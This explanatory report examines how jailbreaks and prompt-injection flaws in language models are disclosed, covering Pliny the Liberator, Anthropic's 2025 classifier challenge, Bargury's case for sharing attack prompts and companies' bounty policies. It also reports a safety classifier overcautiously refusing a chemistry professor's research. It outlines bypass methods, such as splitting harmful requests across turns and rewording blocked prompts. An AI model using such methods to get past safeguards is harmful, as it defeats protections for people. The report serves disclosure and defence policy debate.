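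Three years of open research have not produced a general defence. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain why one is so hard to build. They point to the endless range of possible prompts and the lack of a formal definition of "harmful", without which researchers cannot prove that a defence works. The ICLR essay accepts that commercial systems have become harder to jailbreak in practice, as Anthropic's classifier results also suggest, but credits this mostly to extra layers around the model.

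### Releasing code without a general defence

Zou and colleagues released a tool that could produce new attacks faster than companies could block them, and nobody can withdraw it if later models turn out to be more dangerous. By contrast, a software exploit published after the patch mainly endangers people who have not updated.

The tool probably gave criminals little help. Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks of this type as slow, expensive and routinely worse than those human experts devise. The attackers whose logs Cisco Talos studied got what they wanted with much cruder methods. The people most able to use the code had computing hardware and some training in machine learning, and they were also the people best placed to work on defences.

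Researchers in 2026 still release some material and withhold the rest, but they disagree about what to withhold. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) promises the code but not a collection of finished prompts, because using those takes no skill or computing power. For *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026), the researchers told OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January and shared only templates with the harmful content removed.

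*ADVERSA* (2026) omits its working prompts, but other researchers can request them. Its author did not warn any company, reasoning that the general approach was already public. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) took the most cautious approach. After reporting to Anthropic in April and OpenAI in May, the team withheld its findings for the time being because it expected the flaw to be hard to fix.

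## Pliny the Liberator and Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak challenge

Most of those papers withheld something. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, is best known for openly posting complete working prompts, often on the day a model comes out. OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. By 2:29 p.m. he had posted a prompt on X that got past its restrictions, according to VentureBeat (2024). Anyone could paste it into ChatGPT and get explicit song lyrics or an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray. He was still doing this two years later, when he targeted Claude Fable 5, the subject of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026).

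### Pliny's library, his group and his reasons

Pliny keeps his jailbreak prompts in Libertas, a public collection on the code-sharing site GitHub. A companion collection, Claritas, holds system prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives its model before the user types anything. He also founded BASI, a Discord server where tens of thousands of people swap techniques. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), he said that BASI accepts partnerships only if everything they produce is open.

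He also leads BT6, a group of nearly 30 hackers who test AI systems for clients. The group's stated rule, according to Latent Space's show notes, is that it has no interest in work whose data it cannot make public. John V, who helps run BT6, was less strict in the interview. He said that when a company offers early access to new technology on condition of secrecy, the group pushes for open data but will accept the condition if it would otherwise lose access: "we're open source up until we can't be". BT6's website promises clients "total discretion" and says its members have reported more than 4,000 vulnerabilities.

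Pliny also reports flaws privately. In another podcast interview, TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), he said he had made "plenty of responsible disclosures" and done contract work he could not discuss. Outsiders see only what he posts, so they cannot tell how often he reports a flaw privately instead, or why.

Pliny's main argument for openness is that people have a right to know what is in a tool they use to think. He told TWiT that a billion people now consult a chatbot about everyday decisions and that they deserve an "ingredient list". That is a good argument for publishing system prompts, which show how a company steers its model's answers. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because users can learn that a safeguard fails without seeing the prompt that defeats it.

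Pliny also thinks safeguards do little good, because if one company blocked his techniques, a serious criminal would download an open model and strip out its restrictions. He would rather prevent harm in the physical world, the way limits on sales of the cold medicine pseudoephedrine make methamphetamine harder to produce. But he concedes that safeguards might be worth more if the leading companies' models were far ahead of open ones. The comparison with cold medicine also applies only where a criminal needs materials that sellers can refuse to supply, which is true of most chemical weapons but not of malware.

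Safeguards can also block harmless research. Pliny says Claude's classifier kept refusing research questions from a chemistry professor who ran a non-profit, so Pliny jailbroke the model to get him the answers.

Pliny describes his motives as partly personal. He told VentureBeat that he intensely dislikes being told he can't do something, and that each new jailbreak feels like "a personal victory" over companies with far more people and money. He also called public jailbreaking a service to those companies. They have mostly tolerated it. As of May 2024 they had warned him but not banned him, and by December 2025 they had banned him a few times. His pseudonym gives him some of the protection a safe harbour would provide.

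### The February 2025 challenge

Anthropic built its classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, so they directly tested Pliny's claim that safeguards are futile. In the first trial, which used ten forbidden questions, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype they tested refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

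On 3 February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration of Claude with classifiers. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader checked whether the model's answer was detailed enough to pass. The aim was to pass all eight levels with one jailbreak. Anthropic offered no prize at first. It provided a form for reporting successful jailbreaks and asked participants to follow its responsible disclosure policy.

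Pliny joined in after people on X urged him to try. He told Latent Space that he reworked one of his old prompts and got through about four levels before the page stopped showing him new questions. He resubmitted his last answer, the grader accepted it again, and he kept clicking until he reached the completion message. He then posted a video and explained what had happened. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, published on the first day, confirms that a bug in the interface let him and others advance without jailbreaking the model.

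Anthropic fixed the bug, announced that nobody had yet won, and invited people to try again. Pliny was back at the first level and saw little reason to start over. He asked publicly what was in it for him, and whether Anthropic would release the data it was "farming from the community for free".

On 5 February Anthropic responded by offering $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It did not agree to release the data, so Pliny refused to compete.

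Pliny argued about all this online with Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic. VentureBeat's first-day report already described the task as using the same jailbreak for every level, although one of Latent Space's hosts thought Leike had changed the requirements by insisting on this. Pliny had better grounds for complaining about the grader. Anthropic later found that it had refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. The errors probably changed little, because only 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result.

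### One universal jailbreak

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February Leike announced that one person had passed them all, but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. He said participants had together sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. The Decoder (2025) repeated his account, which was accurate at the time, but the challenge still had a day to run.

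Four of the 339 participants finished the challenge. Anthropic reviewed their methods and decided that one finisher, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak. A second finisher's technique was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and, for the last, part of the answer typed in beforehand. The other two had used several jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, a bug bounty company that organised the rewards with Anthropic. Anthropic paid the $30,000 it had advertised and another $25,000 to the two finishers who had not won either prize, for a total of $55,000.

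Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a live product it could have responded to attacks as they came in.

The 3,700 hours are a fair measure of how hard the jailbreak was to find, but not of how hard it would have been to copy. Anthropic published the broad types of technique that had worked but not the prompts, so other developers learned roughly where to look for weaknesses and copycats had no prompts to paste.

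### Publicity as pressure

A private report lets the company decide how serious a problem is and whether anyone else hears about it. Tim Boucher, who has disclosed AI failures, worries that companies will play a flaw down and "let it ride", because most businesses put growth ahead of repairs. As Schneier argued about software in 2007, publicity gives the company a reason to act, and it also warns customers.

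Boucher would still keep an ordinary security hole quiet until the company had fixed it, because identifiable people could lose money or private data in the meantime. He favors publicity for more diffuse harms, such as a model's bias against some group, where people need to debate publicly how the model should behave. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with chemical weapons is much closer to the security hole, because its victims would suffer badly and nobody needs a public debate to establish that the model should refuse.

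Pliny's complaint about the data is about ownership, since volunteers did the work and Anthropic kept the results. The $55,000 in prizes comes to about $15 an hour for 3,700 hours of work, and only four of the 339 participants received any of it. OpenAI restricted participants further in its later biology bounties by binding them to a non-disclosure agreement.

Pliny accepted some limits on openness, despite the phrase "open everything". He told Latent Space that a company could delay the release, and that he saw nothing wrong with keeping a dataset from a hostile country. HackAPrompt, a competition in attacking AI models, had already run a set of tasks designed with Pliny on the condition that the data would be made public, and he says they were released. John V adds that AI security start-ups already scrape the BASI server to build their products. If so, open collections help defenders,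 including commercial ones.

Other hackers wanted more sharing too. Sven Cattell founded the AI Village at the hacker conference DEF CON and co-wrote the 2024 proposal for reporting AI flaws. *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he called companies' red teaming "B.S." Red teaming is the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Cattell argued that a small team at Microsoft or a government agency will always miss some way of using a model. That supports bringing in outsiders, as Anthropic did. But Cattell asked for a system in which companies and outsiders disclose and fix flaws together, and outsiders could use such a system without first posting anything on X.

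### Fixes that followed public posts

The clearest example of a public post leading to a fix is the interface bug in the challenge itself, which Anthropic repaired after Pliny posted his video. But this was an ordinary website bug with a clear fix, and Anthropic had every reason to act just as fast after a private email, since the bug was spoiling its own experiment. Anthropic also added prize money within two days of the launch, after Pliny had complained about working for nothing. It did not say that he had prompted this, and it had offered a bounty in the earlier trial, so his influence is plausible but unproven.

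VentureBeat wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o jailbreak prompt, but in the same article Pliny said that, as far as he knew, no company had ever fully patched any of his jailbreaks. He said that when people told him a prompt had stopped working, he could usually get it working again by retrying a few times or changing a couple of words. Both accounts may be true if OpenAI blocked that wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

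Pliny says that several developers went beyond blocking a particular wording and trained their models on his published prompts, which made the models harder to break at the first attempt. Anthropic was apparently one of them. He had to modify his old prompt for the challenge because the company had trained Claude heavily against the original. This is the best evidence that his posts improve safeguards, but it comes from Pliny himself, and he says he can still break the models with a little more work.

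He also told TWiT that, to his surprise, many of his techniques still worked a year after he had published them, sometimes on new models from companies he had never targeted. This is evidence against the idea that publicity forces companies to act. They may have no lasting fix, in which case pressure cannot produce one, or they may not care enough about rude song lyrics to spend money preventing them. Pressure helps most when a company could fix a flaw but would rather not, which is often not the case with jailbreaks.

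### The case for a controlled test

Anthropic wanted to find weaknesses before it put the classifiers on its main products. A controlled test suits that purpose better than waiting for posts on X, because the developer can study thousands of failed attempts as well as the few that succeed, and nobody outside gets a working prompt for a live system. Anthropic could also regrade the attempts of two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

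Anthropic restricted its next bounty to invited participants. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the company did this so it could respond to submissions promptly. Prompt replies remove one of the usual reasons for going public. But the arrangement doesn't help people without an invitation, and it leaves the company in control of what the public hears.

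Anthropic did not explain in its account of the challenge why it withheld the data. The obvious reason is that the successful conversations contain both detailed answers about chemical weapons and the prompts that produced those answers. That would justify withholding those conversations, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the hundreds of thousands of messages that failed, which Anthropic could have released with the dangerous parts removed or after replacing the classifiers. Pliny had already said he would accept a delay.

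Public posting also rewards attention-seeking. The first person to break a new model gets the audience, and an audience can bring in work. John V described Pliny as the "poster boy" for AI hackers and said the group gets interesting offers. Someone who reports a jailbreak privately may get a bounty but no fame, and someone racing to be first on launch day has little reason to give the company a week's notice. Jokes and shocking screenshots also spread well whether or not the flaw matters.

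Pliny says he isn't trying to get rich, and he did pass up a chance at $20,000, although refusing it brought him attention. Attackers get the same prompt whatever his motives for posting it. Those motives matter mainly because they affect which flaws he posts and how long he waits, and a habit of posting on the first day leaves no time for a fix.

### The classifiers of January 2026

Anthropic introduced its next generation of classifiers in January 2026. The 2025 version had evaluated requests and answers separately, and some attackers got past it by making each look harmless on its own. The new system evaluates the two together. In tests with human attackers, this change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it needed 50% more computing power.

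To reduce computing costs, Anthropic added a lightweight first check, called a probe, which looks for signs of a harmful exchange in the model's internal activity as the model answers. The probe screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the classifiers that need more computation. The full system adds about 1% to computing costs, far less than the 2025 version did. During a month on real traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, an 87% drop. People like Pliny's chemistry professor should therefore be refused less often, though people working on sensitive subjects will still see more refusals than the average user.

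Testers spent 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against the new system, and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The lack of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of progress, because the public challenge had produced only one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,700 hours would most likely produce none even if the new classifiers were no better. The drop in successful attacks is stronger evidence. In June 2026, as Willison noted, Anthropic was still reporting that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model.

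Anthropic also measured how much jailbreaks degrade the model's answers. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, some techniques reduced Claude's score from 74% to as low as 32%. Anyone who copied one would get a much less capable assistant, which supports the claim that posted jailbreaks are often less useful than they look. Anthropic found this only partly reassuring, because the damage varied widely between techniques and attackers could look for those that do the least.

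Anthropic had promised to use what it learned from the 2025 challenge, and it seems to have done so without releasing the data in dispute. Several of the methods that worked in the challenge disguised a request or an answer, and Anthropic designed its new classifiers to catch such disguises. Other developers, whose models may have the same weaknesses, had only Anthropic's short list of techniques to work from.

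## Michael Bargury's case for sharing attack prompts like malware samples

Security companies routinely share malware samples, even with competitors, but Anthropic kept the winning prompts from its challenge private. Michael Bargury, a security researcher whose team tests AI assistants by attacking them, argued in April 2025 that defenders should share attack prompts as they share malware. His essay on the blog mbgsec, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, is about prompt injection, but its argument depends on the claim that developers cannot fix the underlying weakness, which many people also say about jailbreaks.

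### Bargury's argument

Attackers can hijack AI agents, which are programs that use a model to do tasks for someone, such as reading their email. Vendors responded by asking researchers to report each successful prompt privately. Bargury thinks vendors were wrong to borrow this practice from software security. Blocking one prompt leaves the weakness in place, and he says another working prompt often turns up the same day. If the vendor then calls the flaw fixed, its customers relax, even though an attacker who hijacks the agent can still do anything the agent can.

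Bargury regards this risk as a design choice. An agent that can browse the web, read files and send messages is more useful than one that can't, but also more dangerous if an attacker takes control of it. He argues that customers cannot decide how much risk to accept unless researchers show them "visceral examples of what could go wrong".

Bargury would treat an attack prompt like a malware sample. Windows can run any program, including a harmful one, so nobody reports each new virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Researchers share new viruses publicly so that others can recognise them. He would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor may have made unknowingly and can correct.

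In practice he still reports individual attacks. In August 2025 he demonstrated attacks on six AI products after reporting them to the vendors. One let an attacker who knew only a victim's email address take over the victim's ChatGPT and search their connected Google Drive. OpenAI paid him $1,111 for it, and mbgsec's *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025) lists it as "fixed (injection we used no longer works)". Attacks he had shown on Microsoft Copilot a year earlier still worked, which supports his view that the weakness remains after vendors fix individual attacks.

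### Sharing a prompt is riskier than sharing a hash

Bargury partly acknowledges a gap in the comparison with malware when he writes that researchers share malware "or rather its hash". A hash is a short code computed from a file that identifies exact copies of the file but cannot be turned back into it. Antivirus software can check for a known virus by its hash, so defenders can warn each other without sharing the virus itself.

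Sharing a hash of a prompt would be almost useless, because changing one word produces a different hash. Defenders need the text to learn from a prompt, and anyone who has the text can use it. PromptIntel, a platform for tracking attack prompts, distributes them as text. The software company Filigran offers a tool that imports the raw text of each prompt, along with a detection rule if one exists. VirusTotal, a long-established service for sharing malware, added tags and searches for prompts in December 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence's *Agentic Prompt Tagging + Searches, and new Curated Detection Rules*.

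Bargury himself doubts that collecting prompts will stop attacks. In October 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said the company had built systems to identify and block new prompt-injection campaigns quickly. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, liked the idea because OpenAI can watch all its users for a new attack and leave attackers little time to exploit it. In a reply of the same title on mbgsec, Bargury dismissed blocking yet another prompt as "a PR strategy". He wrote that researchers can now generate working prompts automatically, and that long lists of bad prompts will therefore fail as antivirus software did.

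If he is right about that, publication helps mainly by showing customers what can go wrong, and a video of the attack can do that without revealing the prompt.

Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes about AI security, agrees with Bargury that developers cannot patch these attacks, but concludes that researchers should keep the prompts secret. *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (Miessler, 2025) quotes her argument that a published prompt makes nobody safer and gives attackers a starting point for endless variations. Miessler replies that defences can be worth having even if they stop only 50% to 90% of attacks, and that defenders build better ones when they know how attackers work. He also thinks capable attackers can already automate the search for working prompts. But he says the testers he knows publish techniques and hold back the exact prompts that worked against customers, which is close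 to what Cox wants.

### Which parts of the argument apply to jailbreaks

Publishing a prompt injection warns the people it endangers, so anyone who hears about Bargury's attack on ChatGPT can disconnect their Google Drive. A published jailbreak, by contrast, is most useful to people who want a forbidden answer, and anyone who might be defrauded or poisoned as a result cannot protect themselves by changing a setting.

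Bargury's point about blocking a single prompt applies almost unchanged to jailbreaks. The tests on the DAN prompts showed that changing a few words could restore much of their effect. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that individual jailbreaks lose their effect as vendors update their models, while the underlying weakness remains.

Wrongly calling a jailbreak fixed is also dangerous, although the people misled are more often governments and companies that build on the model. Silence can mislead them too. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in their agents but were reluctant to publish the findings. However, a researcher can correct a false impression about a jailbreak without posting the prompt, and an independent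 tester can confirm that the bypass still works.

Bargury's distinction between prompts and architecture is harder to apply to chatbot jailbreaks than to hijacked agents. A vendor can limit the harm from a hijacked agent, whatever the prompt, by removing its ability to send data elsewhere, but a jailbroken chatbot can do harm just by answering, and its developer cannot remove its ability to write. Some jailbreaks do expose a design mistake, and even by Bargury's standard those should be reported privately. For example, attackers exploited the fact that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers judged requests and answers separately.

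The two kinds of attack can also overlap. Brodt and colleagues, including Bruce Schneier, classify attack prompts as malware and divide a full attack into seven stages. Prompt injection gets hostile instructions into the model's input, and a jailbreak then gets the model to follow instructions it would otherwise refuse. Later stages include spreading to other systems and stealing data. A published jailbreak can therefore become part of an attack on an honest user. The vendor can still block the data theft after that jailbreak has worked, but if someone jailbreaks a chatbot to get weapons instructions, the damage is done once the chatbot answers.

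### Whether developers can fix these flaws

Bargury bases his pessimism on a distinction between hard and soft boundaries, which he set out in July 2025. A hard boundary is ordinary software that makes an action impossible. Microsoft Copilot, for example, does not display certain images, so an attacker cannot smuggle data out in an image's web address. Hard boundaries may have bugs, but programmers can fix them. Soft boundaries, such as refusal training and classifiers, work most of the time, but Bargury thinks some input will always get past them. Hard boundaries make agents less useful, and Bargury says vendors have been removing them under market pressure.

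Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, also tells developers to fix the application around the model, but admits that this sometimes fails. If a company uses a model to review its security logs, an attacker can plant instructions in the logs for the model to ignore a real threat. Thacker sees no safeguard except having a human review every alert, which would defeat the purpose of using a model.

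Predictions of a complete fix for prompt injection are unreliable, and even one person's can differ. Bargury recalls OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling a 2025 conference that the company's research might solve the problem completely. Miessler, in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, remembers Altman saying that a solution would require a fundamental advance in computer science. Both accounts are from memory, and Bargury warns readers to treat his with caution.

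There is a similar disagreement about jailbreaks. Google directs reports of unsafe content to a feedback button in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the button records details Google's staff need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote and reject a similar statement from Google that fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They say some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

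*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea. The researchers gave each defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak techniques. They then had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each example and used these to train a classifier. On average across three target models, the classifier cut the success rate of attacks using the same techniques by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions it had not seen, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. The classifier refused harmless requests only slightly more often than before.

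Much of the classifier's protection came from the imitations. Without them, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, counting both the original and altered techniques, compared with 1.3% with the full set. A simpler filter that looked for text patterns also did well against the original techniques, but much less well against altered ones.

These results suggest that "fixing a jailbreak" can mean several things:

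- **Blocking a prompt** stops one wording. A developer can do this quickly, and an attacker may need to change only a few words to get around it.
- **Blocking a technique** stops most prompts that use the same trick, however the attacker words them. This usually requires a classifier trained on many variations.
- **Blocking a class** stops a whole family of related techniques, including ones that nobody has tried yet.

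The experiment is strong evidence that developers can block a technique after seeing one example, and reasonable evidence that the defence extends to close variants. It is weaker evidence that the defence covers a broad class of attacks, because the altered attacks were adaptations of the six known techniques. The attacks were also automated, so no determined person was studying the new classifier for a way around it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how the system responds might do that. The models in the experiment are also now more than two years old.

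Google and its critics are therefore partly discussing different problems. Making a model itself resist every jailbreak does look like long-term work, and nobody has managed it. Blocking a reported technique can take much less time, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 showed in 2026. That undermines the case for immediate publication, because a private report gives the developer a chance to protect people before attackers learn the technique. Peng and colleagues also recommend bug bounties and responsible disclosure as ways to spot new jailbreaks early.

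### How the time to a fix affects an embargo

A simple model shows how quickly rediscovery can undo an embargo. Suppose that other people rediscover a jailbreak at a constant average rate of *r* per day, independently of one another, and the developer needs *F* days to block it. The chance that at least one person finds it before the fix is

1 − exp(−*rF*).

These numbers are invented, since nobody has good data on how often people rediscover jailbreaks. If the rate is 0.02 per day, or one rediscovery every 50 days on average, the chance that someone rediscovers a jailbreak before the fix is about 24% if the fix takes 14 days and 83% if it takes 90.

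| Invented rate of rediscovery | Fix in 3 days | Fix in 14 days | Fix in 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.002 per day | 0.6% | 3% | 16% |
| 0.02 per day | 6% | 24% | 83% |
| 0.2 per day | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The delay has an even larger effect on how long people are exposed. At a rate of 0.02, someone else would have the jailbreak for about two days on average before a fix that takes 14 days, but for about 48 days before one that takes 90. Developers can therefore shorten exposure considerably by working faster. If a finder agrees to a long embargo, attackers may already have the jailbreak while the finder is still keeping it secret from everyone else.

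The length of an embargo should depend on how long the developer needs to block the technique. The 90 days traditional for software is too long for a jailbreak that a developer can block in two weeks, especially if the jailbreak is easy to find. A longer embargo does less harm if the jailbreak took specialists months to discover. The finder will rarely know how quickly others would rediscover it, but can estimate this roughly from how much skill the search required and whether others are already close.

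### When no fix comes

If the developer never fixes the flaw, the chance of rediscovery in this model keeps rising towards 100%. Secrecy can gain time, but that time is useful only if someone is working on a defence or otherwise limiting the damage.

Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* describes how the AI security company reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. OpenAI had no quick fix for GPT-3, and the weakness was still there months later when other researchers found it and their posts went viral on Twitter. Preamble made its own report public on 22 September, after more than four months of silence and with no fix in place, according to *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Few people were attacking language models before ChatGPT, so the rediscovery rate is probably much higher now.

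Three years later, vendors still commonly left reported flaws unfixed. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison describes prompt-injection flaws that the researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed in August 2025, and calls the number still unfixed "alarming". Publishing such a flaw at least lets users stop connecting the product to their private data.

Users have no equivalent protection from an unfixed jailbreak. The developer can still monitor for misuse, restrict who may use the model or withdraw it. A finder who wants to force one of these measures can announce the jailbreak and the date they reported it, while withholding the prompt. CERT/CC published partial details of two jailbreaks in the same month as Bargury's essay. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) named the techniques, which affected several companies' models, and outlined how each worked. The outline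 warned every vendor at once but also gave attackers a place to start.

### The extra users that publication creates

The formula gives the chance that at least one other person finds the jailbreak. It leaves out how many people end up with it, which is the most important difference between an embargo and a public post, because a post can give the jailbreak to thousands.

A high chance of rediscovery is not enough to justify posting the prompt, as some more invented numbers show. At a rate of 0.02 per day, the model predicts an average of 0.28 rediscoveries during a 14-day embargo and 1.8 during a 90-day one. If a public post led just 20 people to misuse the jailbreak, it would create about 70 times as many malicious users as rediscovery would during the short embargo and 11 times as many as during the long one, even if every rediscoverer were malicious.

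The figure of 20 may be too high or too low, depending on the jailbreak. There is little evidence on copying, as the history of the DAN prompts showed, and many criminals manage without a posted jailbreak. Older hacking tools suggest the number can be large. IBM notes that state-backed hackers adopted Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, almost immediately after its release. Junior security staff also learned how attacks worked from openly released tools, so the extra users include defenders.

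The formula also holds the rediscovery rate constant, but the rate may jump when a new model comes out, or when a finder announces that a bypass exists and other people start looking for it. It also omits the harm a single successful attack can do. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when one answer can cause great harm, because even a next-day fix would come too late.

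Publication can also have benefits that the formula leaves out. It may push a slow developer to act, and other developers learn that they should check their own models. Bargury's comparison with malware suggests a way to keep some of these benefits without publishing the prompt. A sharing service could give the full text to developers and vetted researchers, and only a description of what the jailbreak unlocks to the public.

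## Private reports that developers exclude or do not answer

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, about a universal jailbreak he had found. He included screenshots of several dangerous answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated response, according to the essay he and Gleave published the following August.

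He had emailed xAI's AI safety team, as the company asks people to do for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Ordinary security bugs go to a separate programme on HackerOne, which pays up to $20,000.

This account comes only from Barton-Cooper, who is campaigning to change how companies handle such reports. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, does not appear to have responded publicly. Barton-Cooper doesn't say whether the jailbreak later stopped working, so the company may have acted on his email without telling him.

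A later report to the same inbox makes his account more believable. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, found that a jailbreak for ChatGPT's image generator also worked on Grok. It emailed SpaceXAI on 12 June 2026 and got an automated response that day. The timeline in Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* shows no further contact before Mindgard published on 14 July. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the jailbreak still worked for Mindgard the weekend before, although Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it. SpaceXAI did not reply to Axios either.

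Mindgard reported the same jailbreak to OpenAI in May but received only an automated response, and OpenAI did more after the BBC contacted it, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a republished BBC story. Mindgard says slightly altered prompts still worked after OpenAI's first fix.

A human reply doesn't guarantee a fix. In December 2024 a researcher spent weeks answering xAI's questions about prompt-injection flaws in Grok. According to Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, xAI closed every report as "Informational", a rating that earns no payment under xAI's current rules. The researcher then published the flaws so users would know about them.

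### What 264 AI companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. The sample comes from lists of AI products that Gartner, a market research firm, compiled in nine categories. It includes developers of large models and companies that sell software for data scientists or apps built on large models.

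The researchers searched each company's website, the main bug bounty platforms and the wider web for a way to report flaws. They found none for 96 companies, or 36%. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text from those 48 into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check that they were applying the categories consistently, two researchers independently coded the same 100 passages. Their agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

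Eleven companies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those (27%) accepted reports of them. Fourteen mentioned prompt injection, and ten of those (71%) accepted reports of it. These samples are so small that a change in one company's rules would move the jailbreak figure by nine percentage points. About 96% of the companies had no written position on jailbreaks.

A broader and more reliable pattern is that companies seem much more willing to accept reports of flaws that hurt them or their customers than of flaws that help a user hurt somebody else. Policies accepted reports of AI flaws described as conventional security failures, such as access to another customer's data, in 29 of 32 mentions, and reports of attempts to copy the model itself in nine of ten.

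Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. They called 46 companies (17%) proactive because these companies tell researchers what to do with AI flaws. Google and Meta, which are among the nine most supportive companies in the study, still exclude jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues put OpenAI in a subgroup of eight companies that took AI reports only through an unpaid form or inbox.

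The largest group, 115 companies (44%), had some channel for security reports but had not updated their policies to cover AI. Such companies do not always refuse reports about AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has patched a prompt-injection flaw even though its policy does not mention AI.

The other 103 companies (39%) were "restrictive". Seven explicitly refuse reports about AI, including Tripadvisor, which first did so in 2018. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many of them may be young businesses that have not yet set one up. Some also build on another company's model and could not retrain it, and an outsider may have no way of knowing whose model it is.

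The study covers written policies, so it cannot show how often companies answer reports. A company that lists a safety inbox but never replies looks better in this data than one that lists nothing. The researchers also could not see the terms of private bounty programmes.

### The rules at five large developers

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI exclude most jailbreaks from their standing bounty programmes. OpenAI (2026) came closest to including them when it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, for problems that could cause harm but don't count as security flaws. It covers hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account bans, and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

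OpenAI put jailbreaks out of scope even there. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It also occasionally runs private bounties on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, and researchers must apply to join them.

Google started a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025 that pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

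Meta restricted its bounty to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still counted Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks. Microsoft's December 2024 rules had no blanket exclusion, but the company generally did not pay for attacks whose output "is shown only to the attacker", as it is in most jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper found that SpaceXAI has an inbox for jailbreak reports but no bounty.

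Anthropic is the main exception among the large developers, with an invitation-only bounty for CBRN jailbreaks and, since Fable 5, an open but unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks. Finders can also sell to an outside bounty programme such as 0DIN, whose *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards, compared with $15,000 for extracting its weights.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

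Jailbreaks are easy to write and reword, as the DAN prompts showed, so an open bounty could attract many of them. A company that paid for each would need staff to work out which were different. Google and Microsoft refuse to pay for issues they already know about, and Microsoft also refused to pay for those known to the wider security community.

The policies that Piao and colleagues studied mainly give reasons other than volume, though volume is a plausible explanation. Eight companies wrote that an AI flaw had no demonstrable impact, and seven that it was expected behaviour. Five said such flaws could not be reproduced reliably, four that the risk was low, and two that no patch was possible. These counts cover all excluded AI flaws, not only jailbreaks.

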